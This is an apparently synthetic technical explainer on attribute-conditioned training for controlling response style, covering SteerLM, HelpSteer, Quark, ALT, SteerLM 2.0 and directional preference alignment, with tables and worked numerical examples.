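Correlation matters because attribute-conditioned SFT learns a combination most reliably from responses that have it. Take 1,000 responses, of which half are helpful and half are verbose. If the two properties are independent, each of the four combinations has 250 responses. With even splits like these, the correlation equals the share of responses where the properties match (helpful and verbose, or unhelpful and concise) minus the share where they don't. A correlation of 0.6 therefore means that 800 match and 200 don't:

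| | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful and verbose | 250 | 400 |
| Helpful and concise | 250 | 100 |
| Unhelpful and verbose | 250 | 100 |
| Unhelpful and concise | 250 | 400 |

Many users want helpful, concise answers, but at a correlation of 0.6 the model trains on only 100 of these, compared with 400 concise answers that are unhelpful. If it learns the separate helpfulness label poorly, it may learn to give worse answers when asked to be brief.

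In general, the number of helpful and concise responses is 250 × (1 − r), where r is the correlation. HelpSteer's correlation of 0.256 would give 186, and HelpSteer2's 0.060 would give 235. These numbers are rough because real ratings have five levels and don't divide evenly, but they suggest that the link between helpfulness and verbosity is a modest obstacle in HelpSteer and a very small one in HelpSteer2.

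Rare values are probably a bigger problem. Five attributes with five levels each make 3,125 combinations, so even an equal spread would leave only about seven HelpSteer2 responses for each. The actual spread is far from equal. For example, few responses can have an expert-level complexity of 4, because it is more than three standard deviations above the HelpSteer2 average. Wang and colleagues list this imbalance among HelpSteer2's limitations and warn that a model could do well on some combinations and poorly on others.

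These counts also apply only indirectly to the SteerLM models in the two papers, because those models were fine-tuned on different conversations, which the attribute prediction model had labeled. The 2023 paper used Open Assistant, and the 2024 paper mainly used Daring Anteater, a mostly synthetic set of 100,000 conversations. The chat models were trained on those predicted labels, but neither paper reports how the labels correlate. It would take a separate test to show whether the attributes are entangled in a model's output.

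### Why raters and judges favor longer answers

A longer answer can include more relevant information, so raters often have good reason to prefer it. HelpSteer's definition of correctness encourages this preference because it includes completeness. A missing detail lowers the correctness rating, but an unnecessary sentence may not lower it if the sentence is true.

If longer answers win more often in the training comparisons, a reward model can predict many of the raters' choices by favoring length, even when the extra text is useless. HelpSteer's separate verbosity rating was meant to make this less likely by training the reward model to treat length as separate from quality.

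A developer can then give verbosity a negative weight in the overall score. For one HelpSteer2 reward model, the researchers searched for the weights that gave the highest accuracy on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model scores the better answer higher. They chose 0.65 for helpfulness, 0.8 for correctness, 0.45 for coherence, 0.55 for complexity and −0.4 for verbosity, so the wordier of two answers scored lower if their other ratings were equal. The researchers tuned these weights on the same benchmark they used to report results, so a different test might favor different weights.

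The newest measurements in this series come from *HelpSteer3-Preference* (May 2025), in which Wang, Zeng and colleagues trained two reward models on human preferences, one on English data and one on data in 13 other languages. They tested both on RM-Bench, which pairs a correct answer with a version that contains an error, sometimes of a single word. The benchmark has concise and verbose versions of each answer, so it can show whether extra length makes a reward model overlook the error.

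| Correct answer | Wrong answer | English model prefers the correct one | Multilingual model prefers the correct one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | Concise | 84.6% | 84.7% |
| Concise | Verbose | 59.8% | 78.3% |
| Concise | Verbose, with headings, bold text or lists | 54.9% | 76.7% |

When the answers were the same length, the two models were equally good at spotting the error. When only the wrong answer was long, the English model scored it higher about 40% of the time. Adding formatting brought the English model's accuracy close to chance. The multilingual model lost far less accuracy, so reward models trained on human preferences don't always learn a strong length bias. But the two sets of preferences came from different annotation companies and covered different tasks, so the comparison does not isolate the cause.

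The English reward model produced good benchmark results despite its bias toward longer answers. Wang and colleagues used each reward model to train Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, and tested it on Arena Hard, where a GPT-4 model compares answers to difficult prompts. Training with the English reward model raised the score from 62.4 to 87.0, while the multilingual one raised it only to 69.8. Much of the English model's advantage may come from its training data, which included more relevant material, such as code. The benchmark also won't reveal the length bias if the GPT-4 judge has the same bias.

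Model judges do have such a bias. AlpacaEval 2.0, which also uses a GPT-4 judge, includes a statistical correction because the judge favored longer answers. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) relied on that correction when reinforcement learning increased their model's average answer length from 1,729 to 2,200 characters. The corrected score rose from 38.1 to 57.6, which they took as a sign that the extra text was meaningful. But the correction only adjusts the judge's average preference, so it can't establish that a reader who wanted a short answer was better off.

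In the same paper, fine-tuning directly on the preference pairs with DPO shortened answers to about 1,500 characters. So human preferences don't always make a model wordier, and the training method and the raters' instructions also matter. NVIDIA told these raters to penalize unnecessary text and to choose the shorter of two answers that were otherwise equal.

The raters also explained their choices in writing. Wang and colleagues had a language model classify these explanations and found that 23.6% discussed verbosity and 8.0% complexity, compared with 61.4% for correctness. These figures don't show how often raters praised brevity and how often they praised detail. Length may also have influenced raters who didn't mention it. One worked example in the guidelines favors the longer of two explanations of photosynthesis, partly because it "gives additional facts".

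### Which values NVIDIA requested

In 2023, Wang and colleagues normally asked their SteerLM model for 4 on every attribute except creativity, humor and toxicity, which they set to 0, so they were requesting the most verbose and most expert answer to every prompt. In 2024, they kept helpfulness, correctness and coherence at 4 but lowered complexity and verbosity to 2. They explain that HelpSteer2 responses are much longer and more complex than HelpSteer's, and that the middle values gave better results than 4. They chose this default for overall quality and don't report a systematic comparison with other settings.

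The same verbosity setting also did not produce the same length in different models, so a user who switched models would have to relearn the scale. On MT-Bench, a test with 80 two-turn conversations, the 2023 model averaged 1,193 characters at verbosity 4, while the basic SteerLM model in the 2024 paper averaged 1,444 at verbosity 2. The second model used a different base model and different fine-tuning data, and its attribute predictor was trained on longer responses.

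In a short steering test in the 2023 paper, raising the verbosity value increased the average answer length from 422 to 1,125 characters, a factor of 2.7. This effect is much clearer than the small change in toxicity that SteerLM had produced.

Complexity moved much less. Raising it increased the Flesch–Kincaid grade, an estimate of the US school grade a reader needs, only from 8.5 to 9.1. The rating scale is meant to run from text for children to text by experts, so a range of about half a grade is disappointing. But the formula uses only word and sentence length, so it could miss a change in depth. In the paper's example, the simple answer about gravity mentions planets and tides, while the complex one mentions the curvature of spacetime.

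The test doesn't give requested and achieved ratings on the same scale, so its results can't be used to calculate a steering error. It also omits side effects, such as whether the more complex answers were longer or the shorter ones less helpful.

An ablation in the same paper suggests that the labels did not act independently. When Wang and colleagues left verbosity out of the training labels, average length fell from 1,193 to 1,022 characters, but the score on TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy, also fell from 0.561 to 0.522. Removing the correctness label raised the school grade from 8.7 to 9.0. These changes are small, and the paper doesn't show how much they would vary across training runs.

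### From ratings to preferences

NVIDIA's next release, HelpSteer2-Preference (October 2024), kept the attribute ratings and added raters' judgments of which response to each HelpSteer2 prompt was better, and by how much, along with their explanations. These judgments had a correlation of 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness ratings. When two responses had the same helpfulness rating, the raters still collectively preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases.

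The paper also weakened the case for using all five ratings in a reward model. A model trained on helpfulness alone scored 93.0 on RewardBench, compared with 92.4 for a model trained on all five attributes. The helpfulness-only model was also simpler to use, because it gave a single score and developers didn't have to decide how to weight the attributes. The best model, trained first on helpfulness ratings and then on preferences, scored 94.1. These scores don't measure control of style, for which separate ratings of verbosity and complexity are still useful.

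HelpSteer3-Preference (2025), as Wang and colleagues describe it, consists of preference labels for 40,476 pairs of responses to general, scientific, programming and multilingual prompts. They trained their reward models on these labels. The annotation guidelines still included instructions to rate every response on five scales, now from 1 to 5, including simple versus complex and succinct versus verbose language. However, HelpSteer2 is the most recent of these datasets whose paper presents complexity and verbosity ratings as part of the release.

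## Training on the model's own scored samples: Quark, textual feedback and SteerLM 2.0

Attribute-conditioned SFT doesn't test whether the model's own responses match the requested attributes. If the model is asked for verbosity 1 and writes text that rates 2, the loss doesn't change, because it is computed only on the responses in the dataset. In the HelpSteer2 paper, Wang and colleagues give this as their reason for revising SteerLM. Step 4 of the original method did use the model's own responses, but only for one round and only for requests with the highest quality value.

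The alternative is to repeat a cycle in which the model answers prompts, a scorer rates the answers, and the model trains on them with their actual scores as labels. Researchers were doing this a year before SteerLM.

### Quark: sorting samples into reward bands

Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022), in *Quark*, wanted to remove unwanted behavior from GPT-2, such as toxic or repetitive text. Each round of their method has five steps:

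1. The model writes a continuation for every training prompt. In the first round this is ordinary GPT-2. In later rounds, the input includes a token that requests the highest reward.
2. A reward function scores each continuation. For toxicity, this was the Perspective API, with the scale reversed so that 1 means non-toxic.
3. The program adds the new samples to all the earlier ones, sorts the whole pool by score and cuts it into equal bands. The toxicity experiment used five.
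4. Each sample gets the token for its band, from r₁ for the worst to r₅ for the best. These tokens are new to the model's vocabulary.
5. The model trains on samples from every band, with the token in the input.

For a sample y in band k, training maximizes

log p_θ(y | x, r_k) − β Σₜ KL( p₀(· | x, y₍<t₎) ‖ p_θ(· | x, y₍<t₎, r_k) )

The first term is the usual SFT objective with the band token as part of the input. The second term limits how far the new model drifts from the original GPT-2, as the β term does in RLHF. It compares the two models' predictions for each token using KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is 0 when they match. After the last round, the user always requests r₅.

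The program re-sorts the pool each round, so a token stands for a rank rather than a fixed score. A continuation that scores 0.7 could drop from the top band to the third as better samples arrive.

Lu and colleagues tested the resulting model on 10,000 prompts, with 25 continuations for each. They compared it with proximal policy optimization (PPO), the most common reinforcement-learning algorithm for RLHF at the time.

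| Model | Toxicity of the worst continuation, averaged over prompts | Prompts with at least one toxic continuation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.527 | 52.0% | 11.31 |
| PPO | 0.218 | 4.4% | 14.27 |
| Quark | 0.196 | 3.5% | 12.47 |

Perplexity measures how improbable a text is according to another language model, in this case a larger GPT-2. Fluent text usually has low perplexity, so Quark lost less fluency than PPO did. The human ratings are less favorable to Quark. Judges found its text less toxic than GPT-2's in 21% of comparisons and more toxic in 7%, but when they compared it with PPO's, each method's text was rated less toxic 12% of the time. On a second set of prompts, for story writing, Quark's text was rated less toxic than PPO's in 15% of comparisons and more toxic in 8%.

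In a sentiment experiment, Lu and colleagues trained the model towards positive text and tested it on openings that GPT-2 always continued negatively. When asked for the top band, Quark continued these openings positively 46.6% of the time, compared with 43.1% for PPO. On neutral openings, Quark reached 95%, so the success of a request depended heavily on the prompt. These results date from 2022 and come from a model far weaker than current ones, so the exact rates are a poor guide to what the method would achieve today.

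The ablations are more useful now because they separate the effect of fresh samples from that of labels. In all three versions below, the model trained on every band.

| Source of new samples | Requested band | Average worst toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Current model | Top | 0.194 |
| Current model | Random | 0.286 |
| Original GPT-2 | None | 0.291 |

Sampling from the current model helped a great deal, but only when the model was asked for the highest reward level. When the requested level was chosen at random, the result was nearly as poor as with samples from the original GPT-2. This is a problem for style control, because a user who wants a middle level needs a model with good training data at that level, and Quark gets its low toxicity by collecting new data at one end of the scale.

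Training on the top band alone reduced toxicity further, to 0.115, but perplexity rose to 21.9 and the text became much more repetitive. As in the SteerLM ablation, poor samples were worth keeping in the training data when they were labeled.

Lu and colleagues suggest that a developer could delete the tokens for the most toxic bands before publishing a model, so that nobody could request them. They acknowledge that this would make toxic output less likely without ruling it out. SteerLM lacks this safeguard because it writes its requests in ordinary text, which a developer can't delete from the vocabulary.

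### ALT: written judgments in place of tokens

A new token such as r₅ has no meaning until the model is trained on it. Abadal Lloret, Dhuliawala and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback*, replaced the tokens with short judgments, on the theory that text carries more information than a number or an arbitrary symbol. Their method, ALT, follows much the same cycle as Quark. In the toxicity experiment, the five bands were labelled "very toxic", "toxic", "medium toxic", "slightly toxic" and "nontoxic", and the user requested "nontoxic".

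With this change, ALT reduced the average worst toxicity to 0.082. That is 45% lower than the original Quark model's score on a newer version of the Perspective API, a substantial reduction for a change of labels. The paper reports a 62% reduction compared with PPO, but that figure is too generous because PPO's score of 0.218 came from an earlier version of the API. When Abadal Lloret and colleagues retested Quark with the newer version, its score fell from 0.196 to 0.148, although the model hadn't changed.

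They also trained a 6-billion-parameter model to summarize Reddit posts, using labels from "Horrible" to "Excellent". GPT-4 preferred ALT's summaries to PPO's in 50% of comparisons, and Quark's to PPO's in 36%. ALT's summaries were about a third shorter than PPO's, and ALT used about 19,000 training prompts, compared with PPO's 116,000.

For this task, the researchers had to change how Quark sorts its samples, a change they describe as crucial. They drew 96 summaries for each post and sorted each post's summaries separately, so that "Excellent" meant excellent for that post. Sorting all the samples together fills the top bands with summaries of posts that are easier to summarize, so the label partly describes the post. A verbosity label based on raw length would have the same problem.

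The comparison with SteerLM used a 2.8-billion-parameter dialogue model. GPT-3.5 Turbo put each answer into one of four categories, and the two methods wrote the category differently:

| Label in ALT | Label in the SteerLM version |
|---|---|
| Harmless and very helpful | harmful:0,helpful:2 |
| Harmless and helpful | harmful:0,helpful:1 |
| Harmless and not helpful | harmful:0,helpful:0 |
| Harmful | harmful:1,helpful:0 |

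Over 20 rounds, ALT increased the number of harmless and very helpful answers by 49% and halved the number of harmful ones. The SteerLM version also became less harmful, but did so by becoming less helpful, for example by refusing or giving unrelated answers. Its perplexity became very large, while ALT's stayed close to that of a DPO model. In one sample, a user asks what to put in a sister's shampoo bottle as a prank, and the SteerLM version answers three times that the sister is not a person living in the world.

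The high perplexity, the loss of helpfulness and the incoherent sample together suggest that training had damaged the model. High perplexity alone doesn't prove that the answers were bad, since even the responses that human raters had preferred in the dataset had a perplexity of about 190.

The experiment is much weaker evidence against SteerLM as NVIDIA built it. Abadal Lloret and colleagues report that they replaced the trained attribute prediction model with GPT-3.5 Turbo, and one large round of SFT on existing datasets with many small rounds on the model's own samples. Their version also had two attributes instead of seven. The experiment is best read as a comparison of textual and numerical feedback within ALT's training cycle. It also shows that sampling from the model doesn't guarantee good control, because both versions sampled from the model.

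When GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote longer feedback, a sentence of up to ten words about each summary, the trained model was no better than the SFT model it started from. The researchers suspect inconsistent labels, since GPT-3.5 Turbo sometimes contradicted itself about the same summary.

### SteerLM 2.0: deriving the ideal response to a request

In Quark and ALT, a model learns what a label means from whichever samples happen to have it. Wang and colleagues began SteerLM 2.0 from the other end, by defining how often an ideal model should give each response to a request. Let x be the prompt, y a response and a the requested attribute values. Bayes' rule gives

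P(y | a, x) = P(a | x, y) · P(y | x) / P(a | x)

The denominator is the same for every response, so it only scales the probabilities to add up to 1. That leaves

P(y | a, x) ∝ P(a | x, y) · P(y | x)

P(y | x) is the probability that an ordinary SFT model writes the response when given no target. P(a | x, y) is the probability that the attribute prediction model gives the response the requested ratings. A response is therefore likely if it is a natural answer to the prompt and a good match for the target.

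Suppose that only two answers to a question are possible, and a user asks for a concise one:

| Answer | Probability without a target | Probability of a "concise" rating | Product | Probability when the user asks for "concise" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.18 / 0.26 = 69% |
| Long | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.08 / 0.26 = 31% |

The request raises the share of short answers from 20% to 69%. A perfectly trained model would still write the long answer 31% of the time, and the attribute prediction model would rate only 65% of its answers concise (0.69 × 0.9 + 0.31 × 0.1). If the prediction model were certain about both answers, the trained model would always write the short one. Uncertain ratings limit how closely SteerLM 2.0 can follow a request. This limit matters for complexity and verbosity, on which the HelpSteer2 raters agreed much less than on helpfulness.

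NVIDIA's prediction model outputs a single number for each attribute, such as 2.0 for verbosity, but the formula needs a probability for every possible rating. Wang and colleagues therefore spread each number over the scale with a Beta distribution, a bell-like curve between 0 and 1. They rescale the score to a value r between 0 and 1 and set the curve's parameters to 24r and 24 − 24r, because a total of 24 best matched the training data. A verbosity score of 2 becomes r = 0.5, which gives a standard deviation of 0.1, or 0.4 points on the original scale. If the five ratings divide the scale equally, this response has about a two-thirds chance of being rated 2, and nearly all the remaining probability is split between 1 and 3.

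### Training towards the ideal

The formula can't generate text directly, because the ratings apply only to a complete answer and a model writes one token at a time. A developer could draw answers from the SFT model and throw away those with the wrong ratings, but this is expensive, as Pandey, Nandwani and colleagues point out in *BRAIn* (2024). SteerLM 2.0 instead trains a model Q_θ(y | a, x) to imitate the ideal distribution, by minimizing

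D_KL( P(y | a, x) ‖ Q_θ(y | a, x) )

If the training data already followed the ideal distribution, this would be the same as SFT. In practice other models and people wrote the data, so Wang and colleagues use samples from the original SteerLM model, Q′, which is also the starting point for Q_θ. For each of 20,000 prompts, it writes ten responses to the requested values. Each response i then gets two weights:

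wᵢ = P(a | x, yᵢ) · P(yᵢ | x) / Q′(yᵢ | a, x)

bᵢ = Q_θ(yᵢ | a, x) / Q′(yᵢ | a, x)

The first weight represents how probable the response should be, and the second how probable the current model makes it. Dividing by Q′ corrects for some responses being sampled more often than others. Dividing each set of weights by its sum gives w′ᵢ and b′ᵢ, and training changes the log-probability of each response in proportion to w′ᵢ − b′ᵢ.

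In the two-answer example, suppose the original SteerLM model responds to "concise" with the short answer half the time, so five of its ten samples are short. Each short sample has w = 0.18/0.5 = 0.36, and each long one has w = 0.08/0.5 = 0.16. Dividing by their total of 2.6 gives 0.138 and 0.062. The current model is still identical to the one that wrote the samples, so every b′ is 0.1. Training therefore makes the short answer more likely (0.138 − 0.1 = 0.038) and the long one less likely (0.062 − 0.1 = −0.038). When the model reaches 69% short answers, the weights match and training stops changing it. If it overshot to 90%, the signs would reverse and the long answer would become more likely again.

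The subtraction comes from BRAIn, which Pandey and colleagues at IBM designed for RLHF without a target in the input. They point out that the first weight is always positive, so training with it alone would raise the probability of every sample, including the bad ones. Subtracting the second weight lets training lower a response's probability when the model produces it too often, and also makes the estimate less noisy.

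Wang and colleagues ran this twice, using the improved model from the first round to generate the samples for the second. SteerLM 2.0 loses much of the simplicity that was a selling point of SteerLM. A round has 200,000 responses, and according to NVIDIA's *SteerLM 2.0* documentation, each response needs three log-probabilities, from the attribute prediction model, the SFT model and the original SteerLM model. The documentation's example command trains a 70-billion-parameter model on 32 machines with eight processors each.

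### What SteerLM 2.0 improved

All the models in the comparison started from Llama 3 70B, and all but the plain SFT model used HelpSteer2 ratings or a reward model trained on them.

| Training | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval 2.0 (length-corrected) | Arena Hard | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 7.96 | 32.87 | 39.6 | 0.603 |
| DPO, repeated | 8.09 | 29.17 | 42.5 | 0.633 |
| PPO | 8.13 | 33.17 | 39.9 | 0.563 |
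| SteerLM | 8.17 | 31.10 | 39.3 | 0.592 |
| SteerLM 2.0, round 1 | 8.24 | 31.10 | 38.8 | 0.591 |
| SteerLM 2.0, round 2 | 8.28 | 29.93 | 39.1 | 0.591 |

SteerLM 2.0 had the best MT-Bench score, which Wang and colleagues attribute to training on ten similar answers whose small differences affect their ratings. MT-Bench prompts often contain several requirements, so small mistakes matter. But the gain over SteerLM is only 0.11 points on a 10-point scale, and the researchers also used MT-Bench to choose checkpoints. Scores on the other three benchmarks did not improve. After two rounds, the AlpacaEval score was lower than for plain SFT, but the standard errors are about 1.4 points, so the drop could be due to chance.

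None of these scores measures whether the model followed its target better, which was the purpose of SteerLM 2.0. The derivation averages over many requests, and Wang and colleagues write that in theory they should sample various combinations of values. They sampled only their default combination, which sets verbosity to 2. The paper reports no verbosity ratings for the outputs, only their average length, which went from 1,444 characters to 1,523 and then 1,472. Those averages don't show whether the answers moved closer to verbosity 2.

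### Feedback as the target, 2025 and 2026

In the closest successor, *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025) train a model on responses paired with written critiques instead of ratings, with the critique in the input. The user then requests an answer by writing the critique it should receive, such as "correct and clear". Their ideal distribution is the SteerLM 2.0 formula with a critique in place of the attribute values. They prove that this distribution maximizes the usual RLHF objective when β is 1 and the reward is the log-probability of receiving that critique.

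They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on math problems, with GPT-5 nano writing the critiques. The first stage used a fixed set of the base model's answers and raised average accuracy on five math benchmarks only from 27.0% to 28.8%. In the second stage, the model wrote new answers on request and received new critiques. Accuracy rose to 38.7%, so most of the improvement came from training on the newer answers. GRPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method, scored about the same (38.4%). The second stage made almost no difference on IFEval, which checks whether a model follows explicit instructions (38.6% to 39.0%).

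This success is notable because ALT's free-form feedback had failed. GPT-5 nano is newer than GPT-3.5 Turbo and may have written more consistent critiques, but the tasks and base models also differed.

Luo and colleagues also tested what happened when they requested different critiques:

| Requested critique | Accuracy | Answers containing code | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, clear and concise | 68.5% | 22.7% | 605 |
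| Correct and readable, but verbose | 61.1% | 46.3% | 722 |
| Correct and clear, slightly verbose, with superfluous code | 53.9% | 74.3% | 659 |
| Incoherent, incomplete and unfocused | 17.1% | 55.6% | 1,442 |

The model clearly responds to the request, but other attributes of its answers change too. Asking for verbosity doubled the share of answers with code, which the request hadn't mentioned. Asking for a correct answer with superfluous code reduced accuracy by almost 15 points. One possible reason is that wrong answers in the training data contained code more often, so the model learned to associate the two. The accuracy figures are for the model after the first stage. There is no similar test of whether the model still follows other requests after the second stage, which samples only for positive critiques.

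When the researchers included critiques that praised conciseness in the second stage, answers became shorter over time and training became unstable. They suspect a feedback loop in which short answers earn praise for being concise, training makes answers shorter, and the new answers earn the same praise. After they removed the length-related requests, answers grew steadily longer. A numerical scale might prevent the loop, because an answer that became too short for verbosity 2 would get a lower number, but no experiment here tests that.

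By 2026 this was a recognized line of work. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, groups ALT with the method of Luo and colleagues and warns that such models may learn to follow incorrect critiques. Some newer research uses feedback mainly as a training aid. In *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (2026), a model writes a draft, then a second answer with a judge's feedback in the input. Training then uses the better answers to improve how the model performs without feedback. This may improve the model's default responses, but it doesn't give users a setting to change.

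### Requests for intermediate levels

None of these papers measures the steering error at intermediate levels. Quark comes nearest. Lu and colleagues plotted toxicity for every band during training and found that at each point it decreased in order from the worst band to the best. The middle tokens therefore had an effect in the right direction, but the plot doesn't show how accurately they worked. All five bands also became less toxic during training, so a given token meant something different at the end than at the beginning. ALT and SteerLM 2.0 report results for a single request in each experiment. The critiques that Luo and colleagues compared differ in kind and don't form a scale.

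Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Precise Attribute Intensity Control in Large Language Models via Targeted Representation Editing*, make the same complaint about alignment methods in general. They say these methods usually push an attribute in a direction without reaching an exact level. Their own method aims for a specific level, but it edits the model's internal representations instead of training the model on labels. *Evaluating the Smooth Control of Attribute Intensity in Text Generation with LLMs* (2024) had already proposed a way to evaluate graded control, and applied it to prompting and representation editing.

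*From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation* (2026) includes the kind of test that SteerLM 2.0 needed. The researchers requested every level from 1 to 7, for one, two or three attributes at a time. A language model, whose ratings they had checked against human ones, rated each output on the same scale. They fitted a line to the requested and rated levels. A slope near 1 means that the output changes about as much as the request, while a slope near 0 means that the request has little effect. The slope alone can't show whether the levels are right, since outputs that were always one point too high would also have a slope of 1. This study, too, steered the model during generation and did not use trained labels.

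## Directional preference alignment: asking for a trade-off instead of a score

SteerLM accepts any combination of attribute values, including ones that no response could have. In 2024, Wang and colleagues, a different team from the one behind HelpSteer, made this their main objection to the method. They give the example of a request to summarize *Romeo and Juliet* with helpfulness 10 and verbosity 1, and argue that this target may be infeasible because such a short summary can hardly be that helpful. In their alternative, directional preference alignment, the user specifies how much each attribute matters and leaves the actual values to the model.

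### Targets that no response can meet

Whether a target is feasible depends on the prompt. If someone asks for the capital of France, "Paris" can get top marks for helpfulness with the lowest possible verbosity. The same two values may be impossible for a plot summary, and a user can't easily tell in advance. Every string of values in SteerLM's training data describes a real response, so no example shows the model which value to give up when two conflict. Wang and colleagues expect "uncontrolled responses" in such cases, but they did not test what SteerLM does with impossible requests.

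Their example of an infeasible target may be feasible. "Two lovers from feuding families marry in secret, and both die because of a misunderstanding" is 15 words long and would satisfy many people who wanted a summary. Ratings of helpfulness and verbosity were also almost uncorrelated in HelpSteer2. A complete proof of a difficult theorem at complexity 0, the level a child can understand, would be a clearer example of an infeasible target.

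SteerLM 2.0, which NVIDIA published a few months later, partly answers the objection. When no response matches the request exactly, its formula still favors the closest ones.

### Training on weights

Wang and colleagues give the model a preference vector v, with one weight for each attribute. A reward model scores response y to prompt x on every attribute, and the overall reward is the weighted sum

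R(x, v, y) = v · r(x, y) = v₁r₁(x, y) + v₂r₂(x, y)

for two attributes. Multiplying both weights by ten would not change which response scores highest, so only the direction of the vector matters. The researchers therefore use unit vectors, whose squared weights add up to 1, such as (0.8, −0.6). A single angle then describes the request. At 0° the vector is (1, 0), and only helpfulness counts. At −45° it is (0.71, −0.71), and each extra point of verbosity cancels a point of helpfulness.

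Because some response always scores highest, no vector is infeasible, but the trained model may still fail to produce that response.

The reward model learned from HelpSteer and from UltraFeedback, a dataset of 64,000 prompts with four responses each, which GPT-4 had rated. Its verbosity score follows HelpSteer's ratings, and its helpfulness score averages four UltraFeedback ratings: instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Both scores run from 0 to 100. Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned Mistral-7B, an open model that had already been through SFT, using rejection sampling. A typical round has four steps:

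1. For each prompt, the program draws five vectors at random angles between −45° and 0°.
2. The current model writes 16 responses for each vector, with the weights in its input.
3. The reward model scores the responses, and the program keeps the one with the highest weighted sum and discards the other 15.
4. SFT on the responses it kept, with their vectors in the input, produces the next model. Original UltraFeedback responses make up about 15% of the data, to reduce forgetting.

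Wang and colleagues ran four rounds, alternating between two halves of the prompts so that the model writing the responses couldn't repeat memorized ones. Fine-tuning restarted from the SFT model every round. The first round was an exception to step 2, because the SFT model had never seen a preference vector. For that round, they trained a model with SteerLM, the method theirs is an alternative to, and used it to write 80 responses per prompt for various combinations of values.

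Unlike Quark and SteerLM, rejection sampling discards poor responses, but a response rejected under one vector can still be selected under another. A short, incomplete answer is a poor example for (1, 0) but may be the best available for (0.71, −0.71).

### A worked example

Suppose the model has written three answers to a question. Answer A has helpfulness 70 and verbosity 80, B has 60 and 40, and C has 40 and 15. The weighted sums are:

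| Weights for helpfulness and verbosity | A (70, 80) | B (60, 40) | C (40, 15) | Selected answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 70 | 60 | 40 | A |
| (0.8, −0.6) | 8 | 24 | 23 | B |
| (0.71, −0.71) | −7.1 | 14.2 | 17.8 | C |

With weights (1, 0), length doesn't affect the score, so the most helpful answer scores highest. With (0.8, −0.6), A loses 48 points for its verbosity, and B narrowly beats C. When the two weights are equal in size, C's brevity makes up for its lower helpfulness.

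The answer doesn't change smoothly with the angle. A wins from 0° to about −14°, B from there to about −39°, and C for the last six degrees. Moving the setting from −15° to −35° leaves the answer unchanged, while moving it from −38° to −39° cuts verbosity from 40 to 15. A model that can write many different answers would have smaller jumps, but equal steps in the angle still might not produce equal steps in style. *SURF* (2026) addresses this problem for weighted objectives in general by choosing weights that spread the results evenly.

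### Answers that no weighted sum selects

We can replace B with a new answer, D, which has helpfulness 50 and verbosity 50. Neither A nor C dominates D, meaning that neither is at least as good on both attributes and better on one. A is more helpful but wordier, and C is shorter but less helpful. A user who wanted a medium-length answer might well choose D.

No vector that rewards helpfulness will select it. Let t be the penalty for a point of verbosity, divided by the reward for a point of helpfulness. D beats A only if

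50 − 50t > 70 − 80t, so t > 0.67

and it beats C only if

50 − 50t > 40 − 15t, so t < 0.29

No value of t satisfies both conditions. As the user turns the vector, the choice switches from A to C at about −25°, and verbosity drops directly from 80 to 15. D is never selected because, on a graph of the two scores, it lies on the lower-helpfulness side of the straight line from A to C. An answer with verbosity 50 would need a helpfulness above about 56 to be selected.

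Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ParetoHqD*, make this objection to weighted sums in general. Wang and colleagues had argued that trying all the weights would cover much of the Pareto front, the set of attainable results where improving one attribute means worsening another. Gu and colleagues reply that if the front curves inward, weighted sums reach only its two ends. They also point out that very different responses can get the same score. With weights (0.8, −0.6), for example, B scores 24, as would an answer with helpfulness 75 and verbosity 60. They worry that training on both would teach the model conflicting patterns.

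This matters more if the goal is a good single answer than if it is a good average. A model that gave A half the time and C half the time would average 55 for helpfulness and 47.5 for verbosity, which beats D on both. The graphs in this research plot averages over many prompts, so they would not show the loss of D. But a reader gets one answer at a time, so someone who wants a medium-length answer would get a very long or very short one instead.

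*SURF* lists several established alternatives to weighted sums, two of which can select D. The ε-constraint method limits one attribute and maximizes another. For example, "as helpful as possible, with verbosity no higher than 50" rules out A and ranks D above C. Tchebycheff scalarization measures each answer against an ideal point, which here combines the best value of each attribute (helpfulness 70 and verbosity 15). It selects the answer whose largest weighted shortfall is smallest. If helpfulness counts double, the largest shortfalls are 65 for A, 40 for D and 60 for C, so this method selects D.

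Gu and colleagues instead represent a preference as a line through the space of scores and fine-tune on the good responses nearest that line. This can produce answers like D, but they fine-tune a separate model for each preference, whereas one directional preference alignment model accepts any angle.

### Vectors do not specify a level

A user also can't request a specific length with a vector. The weights (0.8, −0.6) selected an answer with verbosity 40 in the worked example, but they might select one with verbosity 5 for a yes-or-no question. This is often useful because a sensible length depends on the question, but it doesn't help someone who has to fit the answer into a text message.

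RLHFlow, the open-source project that hosts the released model, suggests starting with an angle of −15°, which puts weights of 97 for helpfulness and −26 for verbosity in the system prompt. The project's example output at that setting is a five-paragraph summary of *Romeo and Juliet*, about 210 words long, that includes a remark about film adaptations. A user might be happy with that summary but couldn't have predicted its length from the two weights.

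The problem is worse for attributes where people want a middle value. A positive weight on complexity always favors more of it, and a negative weight always favors less. A teacher who needs text for 14-year-olds wants a middle level, but could get it only if another attribute happened to counteract complexity by the right amount. Humor and formality have the same problem, so weights suit attributes that a user wants to maximize or minimize better than attributes with an ideal level.

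### Results on Mistral-7B

Wang and colleagues tested ten vectors on 2,000 validation prompts and averaged the reward model's scores for each vector. From the first round of rejection sampling onward, these averages formed a curve that dominated the SFT, DPO and SteerLM models. Each further round moved the curve outward, so the model became more helpful for a given level of verbosity. The DPO model was Zephyr-β, which other researchers had trained from the same SFT model and dataset.

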